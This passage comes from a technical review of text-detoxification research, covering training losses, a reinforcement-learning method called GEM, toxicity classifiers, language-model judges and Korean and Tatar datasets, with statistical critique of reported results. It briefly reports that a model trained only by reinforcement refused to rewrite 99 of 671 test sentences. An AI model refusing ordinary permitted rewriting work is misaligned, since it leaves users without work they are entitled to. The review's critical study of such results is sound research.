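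An older remedy adds a penalty for reproducing the whole offensive sentence, but this also penalises the harmless words that the answer should keep. Abdollah Pour and colleagues instead compared the probability of the neutral answer, p(y), with the probability of an exact copy of the input, p(x). Their additional loss is

−log [ p(y) / (p(y) + p(x)) ]

In their simplified analysis, the probability of any content the two sentences share appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, leaving the contrast between the offensive words and their replacements. On ParaDetox, a classifier judged 91% of outputs non-toxic, up from 89% with the usual loss. The gain was larger on APPDIA, a set of about 2,000 Reddit comments with rewrites by experts in sociolinguistics, where the share rose from 69% to 85%. Similarity to the original fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on APPDIA, which Abdollah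 Pour and colleagues attribute to the heavier rewriting these comments need. In one failure they report, the model replaced a vulgar phrase with "they", leaving it unclear what the sentence was about.

This example, with invented probabilities, shows how the loss treats a pun on a name. Suppose a neutral answer has 12 tokens. Ten are copied from the input, one replaces an ordinary rude word, and one replaces the pun with a politician's correct name. For simplicity, the name is a single token.

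| Tokens in the answer | Probability of each | Contribution to the sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copied tokens | 0.98 | 0.20 | 5% |
| One ordinary substitution | 0.60 | 0.51 | 14% |
| The corrected name | 0.05 | 3.00 | 81% |

The losses on the 12 tokens add up to 3.71, so the average, which is the loss for the pair, is 0.31. The name accounts for about 81% of that loss, so training on this pair mainly adjusts how the model predicts the name.

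Now suppose that only one pair in 1,000 contains such a pun, and each of the other 999 answers has eleven copied tokens and one ordinary substitution, with the same probabilities as before. Each of those answers adds 0.73 to the total, which comes to about 736 for all thousand. The corrected name still adds 3.00, but that is about 0.4% of the total. At that rate, K/DA's training portion would contain about six name puns, and at least 1,508 of the 1,514 updates in a pass would use no pair that contains one.

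Even if puns make up a small share of the pairs, several passes over six examples might well teach the model those six respellings. They are less likely to teach it that any name can hide an insult, especially when the other pairs all show ordinary names copied unchanged. The average loss can fall very low while the model gets every pun wrong, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the problem.

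### GEM: adding a reward for meaning

Supervised training needs a neutral answer for every offensive sentence and treats that answer as the only correct one. Yu and colleagues reduced both limitations with a two-stage method called GEM. It starts with supervised training on a small number of pairs, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own rewrites and a formula scores them.

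For the supervised stage, the researchers took a random 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs, or 2,186. They discarded pairs whose two sentences had a vector similarity below 0.5, which left 2,011. They then used LoRA to tune Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for three passes on a single A800 processor. Both models had already gone through general instruction tuning.

The reinforcement stage uses all the toxic sentences in the training set but none of the human rewrites. The model writes four versions of each sentence, and each version receives a reward:

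reward = 5 × (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity of the rewrite to the original)

A classifier supplies the probability, and a comparison of sentence vectors supplies the similarity. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the average reward of the four versions from each version's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards. It then makes the tokens of above-average versions more probable and those of below-average versions less probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its state after the supervised stage. The method requires a way to rank the model's attempts but doesn't require a correct answer.

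Yu and colleagues report a joint score out of 100 that combines non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency. In the table, "supervised only" means training on the full set of pairs, about five times as many as GEM used.

| Test set | Llama, supervised only | Llama, GEM | Qwen, supervised only | Qwen, GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 65.36 | 69.61 | 66.94 | 68.26 |
| DetoxLLM (unfamiliar data) | 44.47 | 51.34 | 40.57 | 51.94 |
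| Hugging Face (unfamiliar data) | 68.73 | 72.65 | 65.60 | 71.39 |

The improvement on familiar data may be partly chance. With Llama, GEM scored 67.61 without any filtering of the pairs, 64.53 with the similarity threshold at 0.4, and 69.61 with it at 0.5. The 0.4 threshold removed only the 92 least similar pairs, and it is hard to see why that would lower the score by three points when removing another 83 raised it by five. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, and it could account for much of the advantage on ParaDetox. The gains of 7 and 11 points on DetoxLLM are harder to explain this way.

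Both stages are necessary. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage scored only 52.73, partly because the model refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 test sentences.

GEM also scored higher than ParaDetox's human rewrites, which scored 65.36. This does not show that GEM rewrites better than people, because the score counts similarity to the offensive original, which favours light edits, and GEM was trained on a reward made of similar measures.

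With a weight of 5, a rise of 0.1 in the probability of being non-toxic makes up for a loss of 0.5 in similarity. Wang criticises such combined scores because a gain in safety can hide a loss of meaning, and instead rejects rewrites that fall short on meaning or fluency before ranking the rest. A reward can also include a minimum. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), which is about teaching models new languages, describes a reward that stays at zero until similarity to a reference answer passes a threshold. Above the threshold, a paraphrase can earn as much as the exact wording. In GEM, the loss of meaning seems to have been small, since raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowered Llama's average similarity only from 84.5 to 82.4 out of 100.

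Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GEM handles implicit offence poorly, mainly because the training data lacks such examples. The reinforcement stage would also train the model to keep a name pun that the classifier does not recognise as an insult, because the reward gives an unchanged sentence a high score for non-toxicity and the maximum for similarity.

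## Judging a rewrite

A low loss shows only that a model predicts the expected answers well. To find out whether it can detoxify text, researchers have it rewrite sentences it did not train on and judge whether each rewrite removes the offence, keeps the meaning and is fluent. People can judge all three, but they are slow and expensive, so most published scores come from programs.

### Measuring offence

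A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The TextDetox organisers trained theirs on about 5,000 labelled texts in each of 15 languages, none of them Korean.

Lee and colleagues tested this classifier on Korean sentences from K/DA, with and without disguised spelling. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many toxic texts a classifier finds with how often its toxic labels are right. The classifier scored 79.28 on the plain sentences and 56.80 on the disguised ones. Further training on plain Korean raised the first score to 95.06 but lowered the second to 53.66, which is probably close to the 50 or so that random guessing would score. Two English classifiers scored only 33 to 37 in the same test. If the F1 is an average over both labels, a program that gave every text the same label would score about the same.

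Training on disguised sentences raised the score on disguised text to 89.57. However, the same rules produced the disguises in both the training and test sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would handle new spellings that users invent.

Jeon and colleagues also used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely people are to find a comment harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. The K/DA paper reports values from 1.3 to 2.3, so the researchers must have converted the scores to another scale, but they do not explain how. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after that.

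### Measuring meaning and fluency

The usual measure of meaning is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of two sentences. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if the sentences are unrelated. TextDetox takes its vectors from LaBSE, a multilingual model.

Other measures compare the output with a reference, a neutral version that a person wrote. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the token in the other that has the most similar vector, and averages the similarities. The simpler chrF counts short runs of characters that the texts share, so it gives a good paraphrase a lower score for using different words. xCOMET, a model developed to judge translations, scores the output using both the input and the reference.

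*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) checked such measures against human judgement in nine languages. Native speakers had judged the output of 20 systems on 100 toxic sentences per language. They rated each rewrite as fluent, partially fluent or not fluent, decided whether it kept the original's meaning, and chose the more toxic of the two texts without being told which was the original. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when a measure puts the rewrites in the same order as people do and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

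The 2024 competition used chrF to measure fluency, but chrF's correlation with human fluency ratings was near zero in five languages, including English. It measured meaning surprisingly well in Arabic, German and Ukrainian, perhaps because light edits preserve both characters and content. xCOMET was better for fluency, though its correlations were weak in German and Hindi and only moderate in Amharic and Russian. These results do not support the claim in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* that xCOMET has "near-perfect correlation" with human fluency judgements.

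### A language model as judge

A language model can also act as the judge. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave a model a criterion, had it work through a series of steps, and asked it to give a score. This method needs no human-written reference, so it is practical for new tasks. With GPT-4 as judge, the scores for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, which is moderate but well above earlier methods. Liu and colleagues also warn that such judges may favour text written by language models.

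Jeon and colleagues used this method with GPT-4 Turbo to score 100 randomly chosen rewrites from each test set. Each rewrite received scores from 1 to 5 for overall offensiveness, implicit offensiveness, consistency and fluency. A good rewrite scores low on both measures of offensiveness and high on consistency and fluency.

The implicit offensiveness score is misleading on its own. Obvious swearing also lowers it, so a rewrite that turned a veiled insult into an explicit obscenity could get the best possible score. The overall score should catch that case.

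The two offensiveness prompts cover profanity, slang, disguised swear words and prejudice against groups, but don't mention insults to a named individual. A judge could count a name pun as slang, but would first have to recognise the pun.

### How reliable the K/DA judging is

To check GPT-4 Turbo, Jeon and colleagues recruited 15 native Korean speakers in their twenties and thirties, all university students or graduates, including five AI researchers. For each of the two filters, the raters chose which sentence in each of 100 pairs better met the filter's criterion. On average, individual raters' choices matched GPT-4 Turbo's 86% of the time for consistency and 90% for implicit offensiveness. The majority choice matched it 97% and 94% of the time, respectively.

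Agreement among the raters themselves looks much worse. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.17 for consistency and 0.23 for implicit offensiveness. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Jeon and colleagues explain the low values by differences in how people perceive sarcasm, and by slang that some raters did not know.

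That explanation may be incomplete, because the percentages and the kappas are hard to reconcile. If 86% of the answers matched GPT-4 Turbo's, two raters must have agreed with each other at least 74% of the time. A kappa of 0.17 then implies chance agreement of about 69%, which would mean that each rater picked one option, such as the first sentence, about 80% of the time. If the correct answer was usually in the same position, a rater who always chose that position could have matched GPT-4 Turbo nearly as often as the real raters did. The paper does not report the order of the answers. If the correct answer had appeared equally often in each position, 86% agreement with GPT-4 Turbo should have produced a kappa of almost 0.5.

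Even if the agreement is sound, it covers only the filters' choices between sentences and does not validate the scores from 1 to 5 that GPT-4 Turbo gave the rewrites. The closest available check is on the dataset itself, where the same 15 people rated 50 samples using GPT-4 Turbo's criteria with more detailed definitions of each score. They gave an average of 4.20 for overall offensiveness, while GPT-4 Turbo gave 2.72 on a larger sample of 500. Their consistency scores were much closer, at 3.91 and 4.06 respectively. The more detailed definitions may explain some of the gap in offensiveness, but a gap would also appear if GPT-4 Turbo missed offence that Korean readers noticed. In that case, it would also rate incomplete rewrites as less offensive than they are.

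GPT-4 Turbo, which judges the rewrites, also wrote and filtered the offensive sentences in K/DA. A kind of insult that it does not detect will therefore rarely get into the dataset, and it will miss one left in a rewrite. Its possible bias toward machine-written text matters less here, because smaller models produced all the rewrites being compared. KOLD's comments come from real people, so results on it avoid the problems of generation and filtering, but they still depend on the same judge.

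The human preference test was useful but small. Fifteen raters compared the K/DA model's rewrites with those of the base model and of the models tuned on K-OMG and on translated CADD, using 15 sentences for each comparison. They chose the rewrite that reduced the offence more effectively, or marked the two as comparable. They were not asked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, so a model could win by deleting more of the message.

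### The joint score

Competitions need a single number to rank systems. According to PAN, the 2024 TextDetox task multiplied three scores between 0 and 1 for each sentence and took the mean:

J = (1/n) × Σ (styleᵢ × similarityᵢ × fluencyᵢ)

Here n is the number of sentences, and "style" means the absence of offence. The joint score combines the measures for each sentence before averaging, and this order matters. Suppose half of a system's rewrites keep the meaning and all the offence, while the other half are inoffensive but unrelated to the input. Style and similarity would each average 0.5, which looks mediocre, but the joint score would be 0 because every rewrite fails on one of the two measures.

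The 2025 task kept this formula but changed all three components. Dementieva and colleagues describe the changes as follows.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Classifier's probability that the output is non-toxic | 0 if the output is more toxic than the input, 1 if it is less toxic than the human reference |
| Similarity | Output compared with the input | Weighted sum of the output's similarity to the input and to the reference |
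| Fluency | chrF against the reference | xCOMET on input, output and reference |

*GemDetox* reports weights of 0.4 for similarity to the input and 0.6 for similarity to the reference. For an output between the two style limits, the score is presumably still the probability that it is non-toxic. Protasov and colleagues describe the same rules and also give a score of 1 when the output and reference are equally toxic.

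Participants describe the style score differently. Lai-Lopez and colleagues call it the proportion of outputs classified as non-toxic. *GemDetox* gives a formula that averages the probability of being non-toxic with a comparison against the references, but the comparison rewards outputs that are *more* toxic than the reference, which contradicts the paper's explanation. This looks like a slip, but the published results do not rule out the formula as printed. Human references score exactly 1 for style, as the organisers' rules require. Unchanged copies of toxic English sentences average 0.53, which is high for a probability of being non-toxic and closer to what the *GemDetox* formula would give.

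Whatever the exact calculation, a system that returns every sentence unchanged loses surprisingly few points. Across the nine languages with training data, copying scored 0.475, compared with 0.685 for the best system and 0.854 for the human references. In Amharic, copying scored 0.461, higher than the overall winner's 0.446.

The human references have an advantage under the formula because it compares them with themselves, giving them full marks for style and for the part of similarity that carries 60% of the weight. Dementieva and colleagues also ranked the systems using a tuned language model to judge offence and meaning, while keeping xCOMET for fluency. In English, the human references led the best system by 0.822 to 0.742 under the formula but trailed by 0.846 to 0.893 under the judge. Whether a system is reported to have beaten human writers therefore depends heavily on how the organisers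 scored it.

The new formula agrees better with people. Protasov and colleagues found that the 2024 version had the lowest correlation with human ratings in all nine languages. But among the vector measures, plain similarity to the input matched human judgements of meaning best in five languages, which weakens the case for giving the reference more weight. The winning team also used the human reference to calculate joint scores for three drafts of each rewrite and choose among them, which a deployed system could not do because it would have no reference.

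### How a copied name pun scores

Suppose a comment calls a fictional minister, Robert Crane, "Robber Crane", and the human reference restores his name. Suppose also that the classifier doesn't detect the pun, and rates the input as 97% likely to be non-toxic and the reference as 98%. The scores below are invented, but they follow the 2025 rules as the organisers describe them.

| Output | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
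|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber Crane has raised bus fares again. (unchanged) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Robert Crane has raised bus fares again. (same as the reference) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Bus fares have gone up again under Robert Crane. | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Robin Crane has raised bus fares again. | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Robert Crane, whom I consider dishonest, has raised bus fares again. | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

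The unchanged insult scores 0.90, slightly lower than a perfect match with the reference and higher than a correct paraphrase. The rewrite that names "Robin Crane" blames the wrong person, but it also scores higher than the correct paraphrase because one wrong name barely changes the sentence's vector.

The last rewrite is arguably the most faithful, since it states the pun's accusation in civil language. However, the classifier does not detect the pun, so it rates "dishonest" as slightly more toxic. The rewrite therefore scores 0, as does any output rated more toxic than its input.

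If the classifier had detected the pun and rated the input as only 5% likely to be non-toxic, the unchanged copy would have scored about 0.05. Whether the copy gets a very good or a very bad score therefore depends only on whether the classifier detects the pun. Using a language model as judge leaves a similar problem. If it missed the pun, it could reasonably give the copy the best possible marks of 1 for offensiveness and 5 for both consistency and fluency.

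Competition data are unlikely to expose the problem, because they are mostly limited to explicit offence.

### A test for name puns

A random sample of comments is a poor way to measure how models handle name puns. Nobody has published how common these puns are, but if one offensive comment in 50 contains one, a test set of 100 would include two on average, and about one set in eight would include none. Even if the sample contained three puns and the model got all of them wrong, the true error rate could be from about 29% to 100%.

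An average score would not show that a model had misread a few puns. If 100 rewrites are scored from 1 to 5, moving two of them from the worst score to the best changes the average by only 0.08. The standard errors of the K/DA offensiveness scores are mostly around 0.1, so this change would be too small to distinguish from noise.

A proper test would collect name puns deliberately. Before the comments are given to any model, people who know the puns should record who is meant, what the pun implies about that person and what the rest of the comment says. The test should also include harmless altered names as controls, because otherwise a model that "corrects" every unusual name would appear to do very well. The records for the invented minister might look like this.

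| | Name pun | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Robber Crane has raised bus fares again. | Robbie Crane has raised the damn bus fares again. |
| Person meant | Robert Crane | Robert Crane |
| Claim in the name | He is a thief | None, a friendly nickname |
| Rest of the message | He has raised bus fares again | He has raised bus fares again |
| Acceptable handling of the name | Remove the insult and still identify him | Keep the nickname or use his full name |

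The swear word in the control gives the model something to change, so the test can show whether it leaves the name alone while editing the rest. Other controls could use abbreviations, innocent misspellings and real names that happen to resemble insults.

Raters should then give separate answers on whether each rewrite still refers to the right person, whether it removes the insult, and whether it keeps the rest of the message intact. They should also record whether it drops, changes or politely restates the pun's claim. People can reasonably disagree about whether a good rewrite should keep that claim, and separate answers let readers apply their own standard. Raters who do not recognise a pun should say so and leave that item to others, because unfamiliarity with some slang may have lowered agreement among the K/DA raters.

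The number of puns needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an error rate p and a margin of error d, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5, which requires the most items, and d = 0.10, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 puns. A margin of five points would take about 384. Measuring false alarms to within ten points would also take up to 96 harmless names as controls. Estimating the difference between a tuned model and its base model to within ten points would take about 192 puns per model using separate sets, but usually fewer using the same puns for both.

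If one in 50 offensive comments contains a pun, finding 96 puns by random sampling would mean reading about 4,800 comments. Searching for known puns is faster, but it favours famous ones that may have appeared in a model's earlier training data, so the collection should also include recent and obscure examples.

The formula also assumes the items are independent. Ninety-six comments that repeat the same insulting version of one president's name would mostly test a single piece of knowledge. If the set contained 12 puns in eight comments each, and the model always treated a given pun the same way, there would be only 12 independent results and the margin would widen from 10 points to about 28. Each item should therefore use a different pun, and the set should cover many people.

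## How much offensive language the training removes

Training on the K/DA pairs helped most with sentences like those in the training data. The gain was small on comments about news and videos, and the tuned model left slightly more offence in entertainment-news comments than the base model did.

### The K/DA comparison

Jeon and colleagues tuned three copies of an eight-billion-parameter Korean model, one each on the K/DA, K-OMG and translated CADD pairs. The three tuned models and the base model then rewrote 100 randomly chosen sentences from each of three test sets. One set was K/DA's own test portion, and the other two consist of real comments. *KOLD* (2022) has 40,429 comments on news articles and video clips, and BEEP draws on a Korean entertainment-news platform.

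The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Test set and measure | Original | Base model | Tuned on K/DA | Tuned on K-OMG | Tuned on CADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/DA, offensiveness | 2.888 | 1.677 | 1.145 | 1.657 | 1.802 |
| K/DA, consistency | – | 3.263 | 3.553 | 3.227 | 3.463 |
| KOLD, offensiveness | 2.542 | 1.741 | 1.606 | 1.810 | 1.637 |
| KOLD, consistency | – | 2.830 | 3.131 | 3.026 | 2.857 |
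| BEEP, offensiveness | 2.112 | 1.481 | 1.580 | 1.483 | 1.468 |
| BEEP, consistency | – | 3.158 | 3.474 | 2.859 | 2.927 |

The lowest possible score is 1, so a score's distance above 1 roughly measures how much offence remains. By that measure, the base model removed 64% of the offence in K/DA's sentences and the model tuned on K/DA removed 92%. The figures are 52% and 61% on KOLD, and 57% and 48% on BEEP. They are approximate, since a step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as a step from 4 to 5. Still, without training on any of the pairs, the base model achieved most of the tuned model's reduction on K/DA and KOLD, and a larger reduction on BEEP.

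### Which gains are larger than chance

Each average has a standard error, which indicates how much it would typically vary if the researchers drew another 100 sentences. For the difference between two averages, the standard error is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For offensiveness on K/DA's sentences, this gives √(0.115² + 0.142²) = 0.183. The gain of 0.532 is 2.9 times that. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. The table gives each gain over the base model, with the ratio in brackets. Negative numbers mean the base model did better.

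| Measure | K/DA | KOLD | BEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall offensiveness | 0.53 (2.9) | 0.14 (0.9) | −0.10 (−0.7) |
| Implicit offensiveness | 0.45 (4.0) | 0.12 (0.9) | −0.11 (−1.0) |
| Perspective score | 0.43 (4.9) | 0.08 (0.9) | −0.01 (−0.2) |
| Consistency | 0.29 (1.6) | 0.30 (1.3) | 0.32 (1.5) |
| Fluency | 0.11 (0.6) | 0.31 (1.7) | 0.22 (1.2) |

The ratio of 2.9 is probably too low, because the standard error of 0.142 for the tuned model cannot be right. If 100 scores between 1 and 5 average 1.145, nearly all of them must be close to 1, so the standard error can be at most about 0.075. Even at that maximum, the ratio would be 3.9. The printed figure may be a typo for 0.042, which would be close to the 0.048 for implicit offensiveness and give a ratio of 4.3. The gain on K/DA's own sentences is therefore much larger than chance would explain.

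On KOLD, the K/DA model's averages improved on all five measures, as Jeon and colleagues report, but none improved by two standard errors. The five measures are also not independent tests, because they all come from the same 100 rewrites. The researchers discount the K-OMG and CADD models because their gains over the base model are not statistically significant. By the same standard, the K/DA model's gains on KOLD are not significant either.

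A paired test could be sharper. If all the models rewrote the same 100 comments, some comments were probably hard for every model, and comparing the scores comment by comment removes that shared variation. The standard error of the difference then becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the KOLD offensiveness gain would be 1.3 standard errors, and it would take a correlation of about 0.8 to reach 2. A larger sample would also help. If the gain stayed at 0.135, about 480 comments would be enough to reach two standard errors without pairing, and KOLD could easily supply them.

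The consistency gain is about 0.3 on all three test sets. It falls short of the threshold on each one, but the average of the three gains is 2.5 times its standard error. Better preservation of meaning therefore seems to carry over to real comments, while the additional removal of offence mostly does not. This may be because the K/DA pairs teach the model to copy. On an unfamiliar kind of comment, copying keeps the meaning but can also keep the insult, which would explain why the tuned model was more consistent than the base model on BEEP but slightly more offensive.

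### Why the gain shrinks on real comments

Jeon and colleagues blame the decline on the narrow range of K/DA's neutral sentences. This is plausible, since casual messages about food and weather have little in common with comments on celebrities. However, the researchers did not test this by training a model on more varied sentences, and K/DA's test portion differs from the other two sets in more than topic.

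GPT-4 Turbo generated the offensive sentences in both the training and test portions of K/DA, using the same prompt and forum slang. A tuned model could learn to remove insults written in GPT-4 Turbo's style without learning much about how Koreans insult people. More varied neutral sentences would not solve that problem.

The training and test portions may also overlap. Lee and colleagues found that the dataset often pairs one neutral sentence with several near-identical offensive ones. In their audit, all the annotators accepted 5,160 of the 7,555 pairs. The further cut to 2,294 came from dropping very short sentences and keeping only one offensive version of each neutral sentence. (The share of faulty pairs is thus closer to a third than to 70%.)

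Jeon and colleagues do not explain how they split the pairs. If they split them randomly, and a test sentence had one near-duplicate, there was about an 80% chance that the duplicate was in the training set, paired with the exact neutral sentence the model was supposed to produce. The results on K/DA's own sentences would then partly reflect memorization. Keeping all pairs that share a neutral sentence in the same set would rule this out.

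According to *KOLD*, offensive Korean comments often leave out whom they target, and the title of the article or video helps a model identify the target. A rewriting model that sees only the comment has to guess the target or leave it out too. This may be why every model in the comparison except the one tuned on K-OMG had its lowest consistency on KOLD.

In the human preference test, raters favoured the K/DA model over the base model and both of the other tuned models. This supports GPT-4 Turbo's scores, because the raters were people and not the model that wrote the data. But each comparison used only 15 sentences, so even if the K/DA model had won on 12 of them, its true win rate could be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

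### Why the other pairs hardly helped

Training on K-OMG and translated CADD removed little offensive language because neither dataset pairs offensive text with a rewrite of it. In K-OMG, an insult shares few words with the tweet that provoked it, so a model cannot predict the tweet by copying from the insult. The model can reduce its loss by learning what Korean tweets generally look like, but it learns almost nothing about which words to replace.

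Such training did less damage than one might expect, since a model that imitated the K-OMG pairs well would have answered every insult with an unrelated tweet. On K/DA's sentences, the K-OMG model scored 3.23 for consistency, almost the same as the base model's 3.26, so the training seems to have left its behaviour largely intact. There are signs of harm on BEEP, where the K-OMG and CADD models scored 2.86 and 2.93, compared with 3.16 for the base model and 3.47 for the K/DA model. The K/DA model's lead over each of the other two tuned models is more than 2.5 standard errors, so on BEEP the choice of training pairs had a much clearer effect on how well the rewrites kept the original meaning than on how offensive they were.

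Jeon and colleagues conclude that consistent pairs are crucial. The mechanism makes sense, but the three datasets also differ in their topics, their kinds of insult and, for CADD, the quality of the translation. The researchers don't report a more direct test, which would train one model on K/DA as it stands and another on the same sentences with the pairs shuffled. They also don't report training on the unfiltered K/DA pairs, which would show whether the filters help enough to justify using them.

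Tuning on K-OMG and CADD, which used the same format as K/DA, brought no clear gain. This suggests that the content of the K/DA pairs mattered, and that tuning on them helped not only by teaching the base model to follow a rewriting request.

### Disguised insults

Lee and colleagues set a harder task with KOTOX, the dataset they built from the K/DA pairs that passed their audit. They disguised each sentence with two to four of 17 rules, which swap sounds, substitute look-alike characters, scramble syllables or insert symbols. The model has to decipher each sentence and rewrite it inoffensively in a single step.

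The researchers used LoRA to tune three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, EXAONE 3.5 and Bllossom, a Korean version of Llama 3. All three had already gone through general instruction tuning. The researchers trained each model for five passes over 5,505 examples and repeated each experiment three times. They also tested the three models without the LoRA tuning, along with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, giving each either no examples or five examples in the prompt. The table shows the Perspective toxicity score, apparently out of 100, followed by the BERTScore similarity to the neutral reference.

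| Model | No examples | Five examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.89 / 62.48 | 11.51 / 65.70 | 4.35 / 71.03 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.87 / 58.34 | 8.49 / 63.67 | 6.38 / 71.17 |
| Bllossom | 12.58 / 58.69 | 13.29 / 66.11 | 4.31 / 70.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.91 / 73.39 | 7.35 / 76.78 | – |

Tuning cut the toxicity score by 56% for Qwen and 66% for Bllossom, but by only 19% for EXAONE. After tuning, all three models had nearly the same similarity score, although they had differed by up to four points before.

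In all four cases, giving the models five examples made their output more similar to the reference but also more toxic. When Lee and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had often restored the normal spelling and kept the insult. This reveals a weakness in the toxicity measure, because a garbled insult can score low when the classifier fails to recognise it, and restoring the spelling then raises the score without making the sentence ruder. This weakness is less likely to explain the tuned models' low scores, since disguised characters survived in only 1% of the outputs the researchers analysed.

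Their error analysis is less favourable than the toxicity scores. In 80% of cases, the tuned model's output was closer to the offensive original than to the neutral reference, which Lee and colleagues interpret as recovering the sentence without detoxifying it. That probably overstates the failures, because the offensive sentences in K/DA sometimes contain content that their neutral partners lack, and a polite rewrite that kept this content could also be closer to the original. But Perspective may well miss the mockery and slang that K/DA was designed to contain, in which case an average of 4.35 understates the remaining offence. The comparison has no Perspective scores for the neutral references, which would show what an inoffensive Korean sentence normally gets.

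The tuned Qwen model produced less toxic text than GPT-4.1 given five examples (4.35 against 7.35), but its rewrites were further in meaning from the references (71.03 against 76.78). This was despite the tuned model having trained on thousands of references in the same style, so GPT-4.1 was probably better at working out what the disguised sentences said. A developer who uses the small model therefore gets less toxic output but risks publishing something the writer did not mean.

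### Tuned models and general models in other languages

El Attar and colleagues found the opposite tradeoff in a test with ordinary spelling and 15 languages. They trained two models, mT5 and Aya-101, on 35,550 pairs in nine languages and compared them with two general models from OpenAI that received only an instruction. Aya-101 has about 13 billion parameters, slightly too many to count as a small model here. All four models had to detoxify text in the nine training languages and six others.

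| Model | Non-toxicity | Similarity to the original | chrF against the reference | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101, tuned with LoRA | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, instruction only | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| mT5, full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

GPT-4.1-mini removed more offence than the tuned Aya-101, but Aya-101's rewrites stayed closer to the original text. Aya-101's lead in the joint score depends on chrF, which favours a model trained to imitate the references. Without chrF, the two models are practically tied. The product of the average non-toxicity and similarity scores is 0.59 for Aya-101 and 0.61 for GPT-4.1-mini.

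The choice of base model made a larger difference. Aya-101 had already gone through general instruction tuning, while mT5 had not. Even after tuning, mT5 did worse than GPT-4.1-mini did without fine-tuning. LoRA did no worse than full fine-tuning on Aya-101, which scored 0.41.

A tuned model might have its greatest advantage over general models in a language they know poorly. Alimova and colleagues tested this with Tatoxa, a system for Tatar built on mT0-XL. Few Tatar detoxification pairs existed, so they trained a translation model on Russian and Tatar text and used it to translate existing Russian pairs. They kept a pair only if both translated sentences had a vector similarity of at least 0.7 to their Russian originals, which left 38,380 pairs, 31,218 of them for training. They then trained three LoRA adapters on different parts of this data. For each input, each of the three versions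 of the model produces 60 rewrites, and the system selects the best of the 180.

The table shows joint scores on 600 Tatar texts from the 2025 TextDetox competition and on 701 that the researchers added.

| System | Competition texts | Added texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| mT0 detoxification model, English instruction | 0.580 | 0.537 |
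| Deletion of listed words | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

Tatoxa had the highest score of any automatic system on both sets, but its lead over the best general model fell from 0.059 on the competition texts to 0.020 on the added ones. Newer versions of all four general models have since come out.

Tatoxa also has an advantage because it ranks its 180 drafts with a toxicity classifier and a similarity measure of the same kinds used for two of the three parts of the joint score. The general models did not have their drafts selected this way. Some of Tatoxa's 0.982 for non-toxicity may therefore come from picking drafts that happen to score well on the classifier. Scoring one unselected draft from Tatoxa, or applying the same selection to 180 drafts from each general model, would separate the effect of training from that of selection.

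A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that tuning on a few hundred pairs has a modest effect. An mT0 detoxification model trained on 400 human-written Tatar pairs scored 0.560 on the added texts, slightly above the 0.537 in the table. Training on 400 French pairs gave almost the same score, 0.557, so the model may have learned more about the general task than about Tatar insults. With larger training sets, scores on the Tatar texts stopped improving after roughly 7,000 English pairs or 5,000 Russian pairs. K/DA's 6,055 training pairs are in the same range, though more data could stop helping at a different point when the training and test languages match.

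GPT-5 and Claude scored lower overall than simple deletion on the competition texts, but this does not mean that they left more offensive language. GPT-5 scored higher than deletion for non-toxicity (0.900 against 0.777) but lower for similarity to the original (0.734 against 0.896). Alimova and colleagues suggest that the general models rewrite too much because they know little Tatar, and even less Tatar slang.

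For some languages, even a few hundred pairs are hard to obtain. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* describes a system without a language model, built from 178 pairs per language on a laptop without a graphics processor. The system uses a simple classifier based on word frequencies to classify sentences as toxic or not. If a sentence is toxic, the system looks for the same sentence in its collection and returns the human rewrite. If it finds no match, it replaces individual words using a list.

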